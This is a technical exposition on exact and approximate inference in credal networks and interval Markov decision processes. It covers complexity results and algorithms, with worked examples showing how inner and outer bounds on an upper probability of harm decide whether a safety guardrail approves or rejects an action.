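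The restrictions to two-valued variables and to graphs without loops both matter. The possible distributions of a three-valued variable form a region in a plane, and the number of corners of that region can grow with every step. In a graph with loops, two intervals that meet at a variable may depend on the same earlier choice, so combining their worst cases can describe a situation that no single choice would produce.

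### Results by graph and independence concept

In a naive Bayes network, one variable is the only parent of all the others. A hidden Markov model has a chain of hidden states, each with an observable child, such as a sensor reading. In a tree, every variable has at most one parent.

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If an algorithm removes variables one at a time in the best order, the treewidth is one less than the largest number of variables it has to consider together at any step. For yes-or-no variables, a treewidth of 20 means considering 21 variables together, which have about two million combinations of values, and a treewidth of 40 means about two trillion combinations.

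The next table combines results from Mauá and colleagues and from the survey by Mauá and Cozman. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Graph and query | Ordinary Bayesian network | Strong extension | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial, same answer |
| Hidden Markov model, latest hidden state | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial, same answer |
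| Hidden Markov model, other queries | Polynomial | Open in 2014; efficient algorithms for some queries since | Polynomial |
| Tree, no observations | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial, same answer |
| Tree with observations | Polynomial | NP-hard, even if one variable has three values and the rest have two | Polynomial |
| Polytree, two values per variable | Polynomial | Polynomial (2U) | Open in 2014 |
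| Polytree, up to three values per variable | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Bounded treewidth | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Any graph | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

The hidden Markov result is useful for guardrails because a system that monitors a plant through noisy sensors usually needs the probability that the plant is in a dangerous state now, given all readings so far. For this query, both independence concepts give the same answer, and it can be computed in polynomial time.

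For other queries the answers can differ. Mauá and colleagues give an example with two independent yes-or-no variables, each of which is "yes" with a probability in [0.5, 0.6]. The probability that the two agree lies between 0.5 and 0.52 under the strong extension, and between 5/11 and 5/9 (about 0.455 and 0.556) under epistemic irrelevance. The second range is wider because epistemic irrelevance lets one variable's value change the other's probability within [0.5, 0.6]. At the upper limit of 5/9, the first variable is "yes" with probability 0.6 if the second is "yes" and 0.5 if the second is "no".

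The upper probability under epistemic irrelevance is always at least as high as under strong independence. In a tree with observations, it therefore gives a bound that is valid under both concepts and can be computed in polynomial time, though the bound may be loose. In the two-cause network, the two upper probabilities are equal. Under any dependence that epistemic irrelevance permits, the probability of harm is at most 0.34 given a faulty sensor and at most 0.003 given a working one, so the upper probability is again 0.01985.

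### Why a third value makes polytrees hard

Mauá and colleagues prove that three-valued polytrees are hard to solve. They do this by encoding partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

Their network works like a series of stages, one for each number in the list. The process starts in state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. At each stage, a yes-or-no switch puts the number into group A or group B. The credal set for each switch is the whole interval [0, 1], so the worst case is free to choose any grouping. If a number goes into group A, a process in state 1 may drop into state 3. If it goes into group B, a process in state 2 may do so. Larger numbers make the drop more probable, and there is no way out of state 3. Let a and b be the sums of the two groups, each divided by half the total of the list, so that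 a + b = 2. Then

P(state 3 at the end) = 1 − (2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ) / 3

This is largest when a = b = 1, where it equals 2/3. The list 3, 1, 2 splits evenly into 3 and 1 + 2, so the upper probability is 2/3, or about 0.6667. The list 3, 1, 1 has no even split, and its best grouping, 3 against 1 + 1, gives about 0.6635. Anyone who could compute upper probabilities exactly for such networks in polynomial time could therefore solve every partition puzzle in polynomial time by checking whether the answer is 2/3.

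The network in this proof has a treewidth of only two, and the imprecise variables are all binary. Mauá and colleagues also show that the problem stays NP-hard when every probability in the network is strictly between 0 and 1.

The difficulty in this construction lies in the last digits of the answer, because an uneven split of a list of large numbers can give a result extremely close to 2/3. This helps explain why approximate answers can be easier to compute. If the treewidth and the number of values per variable are both bounded, a known scheme finds an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact one, in time polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. For an upper probability near 0.02, a factor of 1.01 means an error of about 0.0002. But de Campos and Cozman proved in 2005 that if the number of values is not bounded, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a maximum error, even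 in polytrees, unless P equals NP.

### General graphs and MAP queries

On a general graph, the literature on ordinary Bayesian networks calls the same problem a maximum a posteriori (MAP) query. Such a query asks for the most probable setting of some chosen variables given the observations, while summing over the remaining variables. Andrés Cano, José Cano and Serafín Moral found a way to turn a credal network into an ordinary one to which a MAP query applies. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013) describes the transformation. The transformation adds a parent variable for each local credal set, with one value for each corner of the set, so that choosing a value selects a corner.

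In the two-cause network, this adds five selectors with two values each. If every selector value has probability 1/2, each of the 32 settings has probability 1/32. The joint probability of a setting and harm is then 1/32 of the probability of harm at the corresponding corner. A MAP query for the most probable setting given harm therefore finds the worst corner. The joint probability of that setting and harm is about 0.00062, and multiplying by 32 gives 0.01985 again.

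The hardness proof encodes a logical puzzle called E-MAJSAT as a credal network. The puzzle has two groups of switches and a list of rules, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the first group makes more than half of all settings of the second group satisfy the rules. In the network, each switch in the first group can have any probability in [0, 1], each switch in the second group has a probability of exactly 1/2, and additional variables represent whether the rules are satisfied. The upper probability that the rules hold exceeds 1/2 exactly when such a setting of the first group exists. E-MAJSAT is complete for NP^PP, and Cozman, de Campos and colleagues (2012) use it in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assessments* to show that inference with the strong extension is NP^PP-complete, a result they first presented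 in 2004.

The same network shows that general graphs are no easier to solve under epistemic irrelevance. Only its root variables are imprecise, and their credal sets contain every distribution. Mauá and colleagues prove that the two independence concepts give the same answer for such networks when there are no observations.

### What imprecision adds

An ordinary Bayesian network is a credal network with one distribution in each local set, so some of the difficulty of exact inference in credal networks does not come from imprecision. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof encodes a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables in a network where each of these variables is independently true with probability 1/2. The probability that all the conditions hold is greater than zero exactly when some assignment of the variables satisfies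 them, so even deciding whether a probability is zero can be hard.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability is also NP-hard. To see why, suppose a model has n fair switches, a list of rules about their settings, and an unrelated event C with probability 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁰⁾. We observe that either the rules hold or C occurred. If no setting satisfies the rules, the probability that they hold given this observation is 0. If at least one setting does, the probability is above 0.999, because C is about a thousand times less probable than any single setting. An estimate with an error below 0.49 would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

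When there are no observations, sampling avoids this problem. A program can draw random situations from an ordinary network and count how often harm occurs. About 1.8 million draws are enough to estimate the probability of harm with an error below 0.001 at 95% confidence, however large the network is. A smaller error requires more draws, which matters for very small thresholds.

Against this background, we can state what imprecision adds to the cost of an exact answer:

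- On general graphs, it adds a search to a counting problem, which moves the problem from PP-complete to NP^PP-complete.
- At bounded treewidth, counting takes polynomial time for each candidate but the search remains, so a polynomial problem becomes NP-complete.
- In polytrees of yes-or-no variables, the problem stays polynomial.

At bounded treewidth, one run of ordinary inference can confirm that a given corner exceeds the threshold, and therefore that the guardrail should reject the action. Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every action the guardrail should approve.

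### How exact algorithms avoid trying everything

Exact programs often do much better than these worst-case results suggest. Mauá and Cozman's survey describes one method that removes variables one at a time, as in an ordinary network, but keeps a set of candidates instead of a single table. Each candidate has two parts, one for the probability of harm and one for the probability of no harm. If one candidate is at least as high as another everywhere in the harm part and at most as high everywhere in the no-harm part, the program can safely discard the other. Later steps only multiply by non-negative numbers and add, so they cannot reverse the order.

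Suppose the program removes O first in the two-cause network. There are 16 ways to choose ends for O and the three harm probabilities. One of them gives the highest harm probability both with a faulty sensor (0.34) and with a working one (0.003), so the program keeps only that candidate. It then tries the two ends for F and gets harm probabilities of 0.00637 and 0.01985, having examined 18 candidates instead of 32. The saving is smaller when one choice gives the highest harm probability with a faulty sensor and another does with a working one, because the program has to keep both.

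A second method is branch and bound. The program fixes the corner of one credal set, then the next, and so on. At each stage it computes a quick overestimate of the highest probability still reachable. If the overestimate is no higher than a result it has already found, it skips all the remaining combinations in that branch. The final answer is exact because a skipped branch cannot contain anything higher. da Rocha and colleagues tested this on randomly generated credal sets for one polytree:

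| Values per variable | Corners per set | Possible combinations | Average number of nodes examined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2²¹, about 2 million | 366 | 1 second |
| 3 | 3 | 3²¹, about 10 billion | 7,272 | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 2 | 2³⁵, about 34 billion | 37,144 | 584 seconds |

Newer computers would reduce these times, but the effort varied widely between networks of the same size. In the last two rows, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, so an operator who sets a time limit has to plan for the slow cases. da Rocha and colleagues found that polytrees with up to ten variables usually caused no problems. In 2004, Cozman and colleagues wrote that the largest networks anyone had solved exactly had about 15 variables for polytrees and about eight for three-valued networks with loops.

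Later methods have raised these limits, but no general size limit exists, because difficulty depends on the graph and the numerical values as well as the number of variables. Mauá and Cozman report that the sets of candidates in variable elimination usually stay small enough for current computers. They also note that general-purpose solvers for multilinear programs are a slower alternative that can accept inequalities directly but suffers from numerical instability.

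### Models of actions over time

A guardrail often has to account for what happens over many steps. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process, in which an agent chooses an action at each step, and the current state and the action determine the probability of moving to each possible next state. In an interval Markov decision process, each of these transition probabilities is given as an interval instead of an exact value. The intervals can come from expert judgement or data.

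Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching harm from state s within a given number of steps. It is 1 in a harmful state. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other state. To allow for one more step, a program uses the rule

V_new(s) = minₐ maxₚ Σ p(s′) · V(s′)

Here a ranges over the agent's possible actions, p ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals for state s and action a, and the sum covers all next states s′. This version takes the minimum over a to find the safest policy. To check an agent whose policy is known, the program leaves out the minimum and uses that policy's actions.

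The maximum over p has a simple solution. Suppose that an action can lead to three states with harm values of 1, 0.2 and 0, and that their transition probabilities lie in [0.01, 0.05], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.9]. The program begins by giving each state its minimum probability. The minimums add up to 0.71, which leaves 0.29 to hand out, and the most harmful states get it first:

| Harm value | Minimum | Added | Final probability |
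|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The worst case is 0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.11. Because probabilities must add up to 1, raising the harmless state's minimum from 0.6 to 0.7 would limit the second state's probability to at most 0.25 and lower the worst case to 0.10.

The program repeats this calculation for every state and then uses the new values for the next step. This works because the choice of probabilities at one state and action does not limit the choice at any other, a condition known as rectangularity. The worst case for the whole process is then a combination of separate worst cases. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published this theory in 2005. The work grows roughly with the number of possible transitions times the number of steps.

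### When the same unknown appears twice

Rectangularity fails when the same unknown quantity affects several states. Suppose that a relief valve opens on each demand with probability θ, which is somewhere in [0.1, 0.9] but is the same every time. Harm occurs if the valve opens on the first demand and stays shut on the second, so its probability is θ(1 − θ). There are three ways to compute a worst case, and they disagree:

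| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Treat the two demands as separate choices | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Try only the ends of the interval for θ | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Try every value of θ | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The true maximum is 0.25. Dynamic programming with separate choices gives a safe bound, but it is more than three times the true maximum. Trying only the corners is dangerous because it gives a number below the true maximum. The corner argument requires the formula to be linear in each unknown, but θ(1 − θ) is quadratic and peaks inside the interval.

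Such coupling generally makes the worst case hard to compute. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard when the uncertainty can link any states. They also showed that the problem remains tractable when the uncertainty can link different actions in the same state but not different states, although the best policy may then have to choose its actions at random.

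The same issue arises in credal networks. Researchers call local credal sets "separately specified" if choosing a distribution from one does not restrict the choice from the others. The corner theorem in its usual form and most of the positive results above assume this. If two sensors of the same make share one unknown fault rate, giving each sensor its own interval can overstate the upper probability but never understate it.

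### Tools and sizes for interval models

PRISM and Storm, two free programs for verifying probabilistic systems, can analyse Markov decision processes with interval probabilities. Memory is often the limit. A model with a million states and ten transitions from each has ten million intervals. If storing the next state and the two ends of the interval takes 20 bytes per transition, the model needs about 200 megabytes. One thousand steps require about ten billion interval updates, which is feasible for planning but not for a check before every action. An operator can do this work in advance, since the values V(s) change only if the intervals do. A check during operation then takes only one small calculation like the one that gave 0.11.

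The number of states is the main obstacle. A plant with 20 yes-or-no components has about a million possible states, and one with 40 has about a trillion. Dynamic programming runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of components. A credal network can describe the same 40 components compactly, but it requires the harder search described above.

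### What to check before attempting exact inference

Several checks take little time and can show whether an exact computation is worth trying:

1. Remove every variable that is neither harm, nor an observation, nor an ancestor of either. This leaves the upper probability of harm unchanged and may remove loops from the graph.
2. Look for unknown quantities that appear in more than one place. If there are any, decide whether to model the link or accept a looser bound by treating them as separate. Do not rely on the corners alone.
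3. Find out whether the graph is a polytree and whether all variables have two values. If so, 2U gives the exact answer. Splitting a three-valued variable into two yes-or-no variables usually doesn't help, because their common children create a loop.
4. If the graph has loops, see which credal sets lie inside them. Cozman and colleagues note that if all variables have two values, every looped part has exact probabilities and the parts are connected like a polytree, inference is essentially as hard as in an ordinary Bayesian network with the same graph.
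5. Estimate the treewidth and count the corners of each local set. If the engineers have specified a set by inequalities, count its corners before converting it.
6. Check whether the lower probability of the observations is zero. One convention then ignores the distributions that rule out what was observed, and can still give a useful bound. Another admits every distribution for harm, so the upper probability is 1 and the guardrail rejects the action.
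7. For a model over time, count the states and transitions, and work out which values can be computed before the system runs.

If the computation runs out of time, the highest probability found so far still comes from a real corner, so it can justify a rejection but not an approval.

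## Approximating set-valued bounds from inside and from outside

When an exact computation takes too long, a guardrail has to rely on an approximation, and the direction of the error then decides whether it is safe. An inner approximation of the upper probability of harm can only be too low, so it may let a dangerous action pass. An outer approximation can only be too high, so at worst it blocks a safe action. (The names come from the interval between the lower and upper probability. An inner approximation lies inside the exact interval, and an outer one encloses it.)

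Both errors can occur in the two-cause network, whose exact upper probability of harm is 0.01985. Suppose a search program has moved four of the five probabilities to their upper ends when it runs out of time, with the probability of an obstructed valve, O, still at 0.1. It returns 0.00995, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 approves an action whose risk may be almost twice the threshold.

Another program might bound each factor of the formula separately. In f · o · h₁ + f · (1 − o) · h₂ + (1 − f) · o · h₃, it sets o to 0.3 wherever o appears and to 0.1 wherever 1 − o appears, and treats f in the same way:

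0.05 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.02097

No single Bayesian network has o at both 0.3 and 0.1, so the result is too high. With a threshold of 0.02, the guardrail blocks an action whose actual bound is within the threshold.

A guardrail that computes both approximations can decide many cases without the exact answer. If the outer approximation is at or below the threshold, it can approve the action. If the inner approximation is above the threshold, it can reject the action, and more computing would not change that decision. With an inner approximation of 0.00995 and an outer approximation of 0.02097, a threshold of 0.03 leads to approval and a threshold of 0.005 to rejection. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02 lie between the two approximations, so the guardrail has to keep computing or reject the action as a precaution.

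### Searching for a bad corner

Local search is the simplest inner method. The version by da Rocha and colleagues works as follows:

1. Pick one corner of every local credal set and compute the probability of harm in the resulting Bayesian network.
2. Hold all the corners fixed except one, try every corner of that credal set, and keep the one with the highest probability of harm.
3. Move on to the next credal set, and continue until a full round brings no improvement.

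The search must end, because every change raises the probability of harm and the number of combinations is finite. Its result comes from a real corner of the strong extension, so it cannot exceed the exact upper probability. (The maximum over a random sample of theories is an inner approximation for the same reason.)

In the two-cause network, one full round always reaches 0.01985, because raising any of the five probabilities makes harm more probable whatever the others are. In other networks, the search can stop below the maximum. Suppose a plant has two valves and runs safely only if exactly one is open. Harm has probability 0.02 if both are open and 0.01 if both are shut. Each valve is open with a probability in [0.1, 0.9], independently of the other. If the search starts with both probabilities at 0.1, the probability of harm is 0.0083. Moving either one alone to 0.9 lowers it to 0.0027,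 so the search stops at 0.0083, even though moving both would raise it to 0.0163.

Restarting the search from randomly chosen corners helps. Each start reaches 0.0163 half the time, so ten restarts all fail about once in a thousand runs. In a large network, however, the worst corner may be reachable from only a tiny share of starting points, and nobody can tell this from the results. Simulated annealing and genetic algorithms can also escape traps. When da Rocha and colleagues tried some of these methods, they got reasonable solutions but found the methods hard to use because they have several parameters to tune.

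Local search needs a list of corners, which can be very long when engineers describe a credal set by inequalities. ApproxLP, described in *Approximating Credal Network Inferences by Linear Programming* (Antonucci, de Campos and colleagues, 2013), avoids the list. It fixes the local distributions of all variables except one, which leaves a linear program: maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Standard software solves this quickly, and the algorithm then moves to another variable and repeats. According to Mauá and Cozman, ApproxLP can start from the centre of each credal set, and it is efficient when the treewidth is low. In the valve example, the central start happens to lead to the true maximum of 0.0163. In general, ApproxLP can stop at a local maximum, as local search can, so it is also an inner method.

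The same error can affect a choice between several options. Under a rule called maximality, an option stays available unless another is better under every distribution in the credal set. An inner approximation may miss the distribution that would have kept an option available. Antonucci and colleagues therefore warn that a classifier based on ApproxLP may return only some of the classes it should, though their preliminary tests suggest that this seldom affects accuracy. The later paper *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making* (Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues, 2015) proves that choosing by maximality is as hard as computing an upper probability, which is NP^PP-complete in general and NP-complete for polytrees.

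### Passing intervals through a polytree

Bjørnar Tessem's A/R algorithm of 1992 is an outer method for polytrees. Like 2U, it passes intervals between neighbouring variables, but it also accepts variables with more than two values. It starts by replacing each credal set with one interval per value, which can only enlarge the set.

To compute the upper probability of harm in the two-cause network, A/R multiplies the intervals for F and O. This gives an interval for each of the four situations. It then distributes a total probability of 1 among the situations, most harmful first, as in an interval Markov decision process:

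| Situation | Interval | Upper probability of harm | Share in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| F and O | [0.001, 0.015] | 0.9 | 0.015 |
| F only | [0.007, 0.045] | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| O only | [0.095, 0.297] | 0.01 | 0.275 |
| Neither | [0.665, 0.891] | 0 | 0.665 |

The result, 0.02075, is slightly better than 0.02097 because the shares must add up to 1, but it is still above 0.02. No pair of independent causes produces these four shares, since the first requires o = 0.3 and the second requires o = 0.1.

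da Rocha and colleagues improved the method. Their A/R+ algorithm turns the incoming intervals back into credal sets, combines the corners of these sets with those of the local credal sets, and converts only the final result into intervals. In the two-cause network, this gives exactly 0.01985.

A/R+ still loses accuracy on larger polytrees when it stores a credal set as intervals. Suppose a pump can be normal, slow or stopped, and its credal set has two corners. In one corner, the pump is slow with probability 0.08 and stopped with probability 0.01. In the other, it is slow with probability 0.02 and stopped with probability 0.03. If harm has probability 0.1 with a slow pump and 0.3 with a stopped one, the probability of harm is 0.011 at both corners. The intervals are [0.02, 0.08] for slow, [0.01, 0.03] for stopped and [0.91, 0.95] for normal. They also allow a pump that is slow with probability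 0.06 and stopped with probability 0.03, which gives a 0.015 probability of harm.

da Rocha and colleagues prove that the intervals of A/R+ always contain the exact ones and never extend beyond those of A/R. They measured the average relative error of the upper probability for one query on randomly generated credal sets:

| Values per variable | Corners per set | Error of A/R | Error of A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
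| 3 | 2 | 38% | 3% |
| 3 | 3 | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 2 | 27% | 4% |

The last row averages only five networks. For another query on the same graph, with three values and two corners, A/R+ reduced the average interval length only from 0.47 to 0.39. The extra accuracy can require an unmanageable number of corners in a local step. The program then uses Tessem's calculation for that step, so the result remains an outer approximation.

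*Pseudo credal networks for inference with probability intervals* (2019) presents a different method for interval probabilities. The method reportedly gives exact bounds when there are no observations, and an inner and an outer approximation when there are some. Exact inference is NP-hard even for three-valued polytrees without observations, so a method that gave exact bounds for all such polytrees would need exponential time in the worst case unless P equals NP.

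### Loopy propagation

Loopy 2U (L2U) applies the messages of 2U to networks of two-valued variables whose graphs contain loops, repeating them until they stop changing or time runs out. *Generalized Loopy 2U*, by Antonucci, Zaffalon and colleagues, extends this to variables with more values by first rewriting the network with only two-valued variables. The rewritten network is equivalent to the original, so the error comes from the loops.

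The error can go in either direction. Suppose that two sensors share a power supply, which fails with a probability in [0.01, 0.05], and that each sensor fails exactly when the power does. L2U passes the interval [0.01, 0.05] from each sensor to harm and combines the two as if the sensors failed independently:

| Harm occurs if | Exact upper probability | L2U |
|---|---|---|
| both sensors fail | 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
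| exactly one sensor fails | 0 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 |

In the first row, L2U is too low by a factor of 20. Redundant safety equipment with a shared weakness is common in real plants, so a guardrail should not approve an action based on L2U alone. L2U is still useful for quickly finding suspicious actions or choosing a starting corner for local search.

Another option is to cut arrows until the graph is a polytree and then run 2U. Mauá and Cozman mention one such algorithm, IPE, that can produce outer bounds. But some ways of cutting give bounds that exclude the true probability. Suppose the engineers cut the arrow from the power supply to one sensor and let that sensor's failure probability be anything from 0 to 1. If harm occurs whenever the two sensors are in the same state, the true probability of harm is 1. The cut network gives at most 0.99 because it treats the sensors as independent.

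### Relaxations and interrupted branch and bound

A relaxation makes the search for the worst corner easier by dropping some of its constraints. Every solution allowed by the original problem is still allowed, so the maximum cannot fall, and the result is an outer approximation. The method also works for graphs with loops.

The constraints to drop are usually those that involve products. Suppose that three valves are open with independent probabilities x, y and z, each anywhere from 0 to 1. Three kinds of demand can occur, each with probability 0.01 and never two at once. They cause harm if valve 1 is open and valve 2 shut, if valve 2 is open and valve 3 shut, or if valve 3 is open and valve 1 shut. Then

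P(harm) = 0.01 · [x(1 − y) + y(1 − z) + z(1 − x)]

The exact upper probability is 0.01. A relaxation replaces the product xy with a new variable w and requires only that w is at least 0, at least x + y − 1, at most x, and at most y. It treats yz and zx in the same way. With x = y = z = 0.5, all three new variables can be 0, though each product is 0.25, which raises the relaxed maximum to 0.015.

Splitting the problem tightens the relaxation. If the program fixes x at 0 and then at 1, the relaxed maximum is 0.01 in both cases, which is exact. Branch and bound combines such splits with an inner method. If it stops early, the best corner found so far gives an inner approximation. The outer approximation is the largest overestimate among the open branches, or the best corner's value if that is higher.

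In the two-cause network, one split is enough to approve the action at a threshold of 0.02. Bounding each factor separately gives 0.00999 with o fixed at 0.1 and 0.01997 with o fixed at 0.3. The upper probability is therefore at most 0.01997, and the program does not need to compute the exact value of 0.01985.

The search order affects how tight the bounds are if the program is interrupted. Breadth-first search keeps many branches open and improves the bounds gradually, but it may need an enormous amount of memory. Depth-first search follows one promising branch at a time and needs little memory, but its outer approximation may stay high while an early branch with a large overestimate remains open.

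de Campos and Cozman also found a way to rewrite the whole problem as an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables select the corners. Ordinary integer-programming software then supplies a bound on each side. Such software works with rounded numbers and accepts small violations of the constraints, so an "outer" result may be slightly too low. Anyone who relies on it for a threshold like 10⁻⁴ should add a margin for this error or check the bound with exact arithmetic.

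### A scheme with a guaranteed error

None of these methods promises in advance how large its error will be after a given amount of work. Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012), in *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time*, give a method that does, for networks with bounded treewidth and a bounded number of values per variable. The user chooses a relative error ε, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the network and 1/ε. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks*, state the guarantee for an exact upper probability p* and a result p:

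p* / (1 + ε) ≤ p ≤ p*

The result is therefore an inner approximation, and a guardrail that compared it directly with the threshold could approve a dangerous action. But multiplying it by 1 + ε gives an outer approximation. With ε = 0.1, the scheme would return between 0.01805 and 0.01985 for the two-cause network, and the corrected bound would be between 0.01985 and 0.02184. The engineers would need an ε of about 0.0075 or less to be certain of approving this action at a threshold of 0.02.

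A relative guarantee suits small thresholds. If the upper probability is 10⁻⁴, an ε of 0.1 keeps the error below 10⁻⁵, whereas a guarantee of absolute error below 0.001 would be useless.

The scheme is a variant of variable elimination that keeps a set of candidates, each with a part for harm and a part for no harm. It divides the range of possible values into bands, where the top of each band is α times the bottom. If each number in one candidate falls in the same band as the corresponding number in another, the program discards one of them. With n variables, α is 1 + ε/(4n). The errors multiply from step to step, but they change each part by a factor of at most αⁿ, and therefore the final probability by a factor of at most α²ⁿ. For 20 variables and ε = 0.1, α is 1.00125 and α⁴⁰ is about 1.051, well below the guaranteed factor of 1.1.

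The bands limit the number of candidates, but that limit can be huge. In this example, there are about 11,000 bands between 10⁻⁶ and 1. A candidate for a single two-valued variable has four numbers, so there are about 10¹⁶ combinations of bands. Mauá (2013), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Discrete Probabilistic Reasoning Tasks*, concedes that the worst-case running time is too high for current computers. In practice, far fewer candidates appear. In the 2011 tests on networks with loops, 20 two-valued variables and two options per local set, the largest set had about 29,000 candidates on average, compared with about 38,000 for the exact method.

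### Where no such scheme can exist

Both restrictions on the network are necessary unless P equals NP. To see why treewidth matters, consider a list of rules about on-off switches, where each switch can be on with any probability from 0 to 1. If some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules, the upper probability that they hold is 1, because each switch's probability can be set to 0 or 1 to match that setting. Otherwise, the upper probability is 0. Any method with a guaranteed absolute error below 0.5 could therefore determine whether such a setting exists, which is an NP-complete problem.

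This network has no observations, so sampling would estimate any one corner well, but finding the right corner would still be hard.

The number of values each variable can take matters even in a polytree. Suppose there are 100 rules, each of which requires at least one of several switches to be in a given position. The network picks one rule at random and passes its number along a chain, and the switches are connected to the chain one at a time. If a switch satisfies the rule, the chain moves to a "satisfied" state and stays there. Each variable in the chain needs 101 values, one for each rule and one for "satisfied". The upper probability of ending in "satisfied" is 1 if some setting of the switches satisfies all 100 rules, and at most 0.99 if none does. An approximation scheme with ε = 0.005 could distinguish these cases, and for longer lists 1/ε would grow only in proportion to the number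 of rules. De Campos and Cozman proved a stronger theorem in 2005 that also rules out much coarser guarantees.

The outer methods remain safe despite these results. A/R+ gives a valid outer approximation for every polytree, and a sound relaxation gives one for every credal network. The theorems rule out a fast method that also guarantees a small gap between the bound and the exact value in all cases.

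### Running times and errors in published tests

Mauá and colleagues compared three methods in 2011 on random networks with a treewidth of at most four. Each network had observations on all variables without children and a query about a variable without parents. The local sets in these tests contained complete conditional tables, so choosing one table fixed the distributions for all parent values together. Each run had up to 12 hours of processor time and 2 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the share of networks solved and the median time for those solved:

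| Graph | Variables | Values | Tables per set | Exact elimination | Scheme with ε = 0.1 | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 10 | 2 | 2 | 100%, 0.04 s | 100%, 0.04 s | 100%, 2 s |
| Polytree | 10 | 4 | 4 | 100%, 4 s | 100%, 4 s | 6%, 15,101 s |
| Tree | 20 | 4 | 2 | 96%, 89 s | 96%, 73 s | 13%, 29,022 s |
| Loops | 20 | 2 | 2 | 95%, 113 s | 96%, 95 s | 46%, 8,039 s |
| Polytree | 20 | 4 | 4 | 6%, 20,669 s | 6%, 13,484 s | 36%, 5,393 s |
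| Loops | 30 | 2 | 2 | 26%, 8,560 s | 30%, 4,032 s | 3%, 9,484 s |

Accepting a 10% error hardly increased the number of networks solved. Mauá and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the time the scheme spends comparing candidates and the 12-hour limit, which may have been too short to show a clear difference. They also suspect that numerical problems slowed the integer program. The integer program still did best on the polytrees with 20 four-valued variables, so no method was best on all the networks.

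Some cases also take much longer than is typical. For the ten-variable polytrees in the second row, exact elimination took a median of 4 seconds but an average of 1,977 seconds. A guardrail that needs an answer within milliseconds could use these methods only if operators ran them in advance.

Mauá's thesis repeats the comparison between the scheme and the integer program on 1,860 networks. The scheme solved 805 and the integer program 357. Mauá counted a network as solved by the integer program once the bounds were less than 10⁻⁴ apart. This tolerance is small enough for most purposes, but it equals the threshold in Dalrymple's sample specification.

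Combining a fast inner method with a fast outer one seems more promising for guardrails. On polytrees, da Rocha and colleagues found that local search usually reached the exact answer and that the gap between local search and A/R+ was typically very small. In one query with up to 3⁵⁰ combinations of corners, local search had a relative error of 0.2% and A/R+ had one of 1.5%. If the exact value were 0.0195, a 1.5% error would give an outer approximation of about 0.0198, which is low enough to approve the action at a threshold of 0.02. Mauá and Cozman report that ApproxLP was more accurate than generalized loopy 2U and an older local search in preliminary experiments.

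All these networks were random, so average errors on them are weak evidence about a model of a real plant, which may have very small harm probabilities and strict logical rules. Engineers can bound the error in each case by measuring the gap between the inner and outer approximations on their own model.

### Newer queries and solvers

In 2023, Radu Marinescu and co-authors studied credal marginal MAP, which is a MAP query on a network with imprecise probabilities. They tried exact methods, local search and mini-buckets. A mini-bucket method splits a large calculation into smaller ones and allows shared variables to take different values in each. In an ordinary marginal MAP query, this can only raise the maximum. Since the upper probability of harm can be written as an ordinary marginal MAP query, mini-buckets can supply an outer approximation for it, while local search supplies an inner one.

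Logical credal networks attach probability intervals to logical formulas, such as "if the valve is obstructed and the alarm is off, harm occurs". Exact inference requires solving a non-linear program that may have many local maxima. A solver that stops at a local maximum below the global one underestimates the upper probability, even if the program describes the model perfectly. Marinescu and co-authors have proposed a faster method that passes messages between smaller programs. If these programs leave out constraints, they raise the estimate, whereas local maxima lower it, so a guardrail should not rely on the error having a particular direction without a proof for its solver.

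Probabilistic circuits represent a distribution as a network of sums and products, which lets a computer answer many queries in one pass. In a credal circuit, the weights of the sums may vary within credal sets. For one family of these circuits, algorithms can compute the upper probability of an observation exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the circuit. For the conditional probability of a single variable, the result may be an outer approximation if parts of the circuit share components, so any error makes the bounds too wide, never too narrow. Another algorithm can check whether the result is exact. However, building the circuit can be difficult, because it can be exponentially larger than the credal network it represents.

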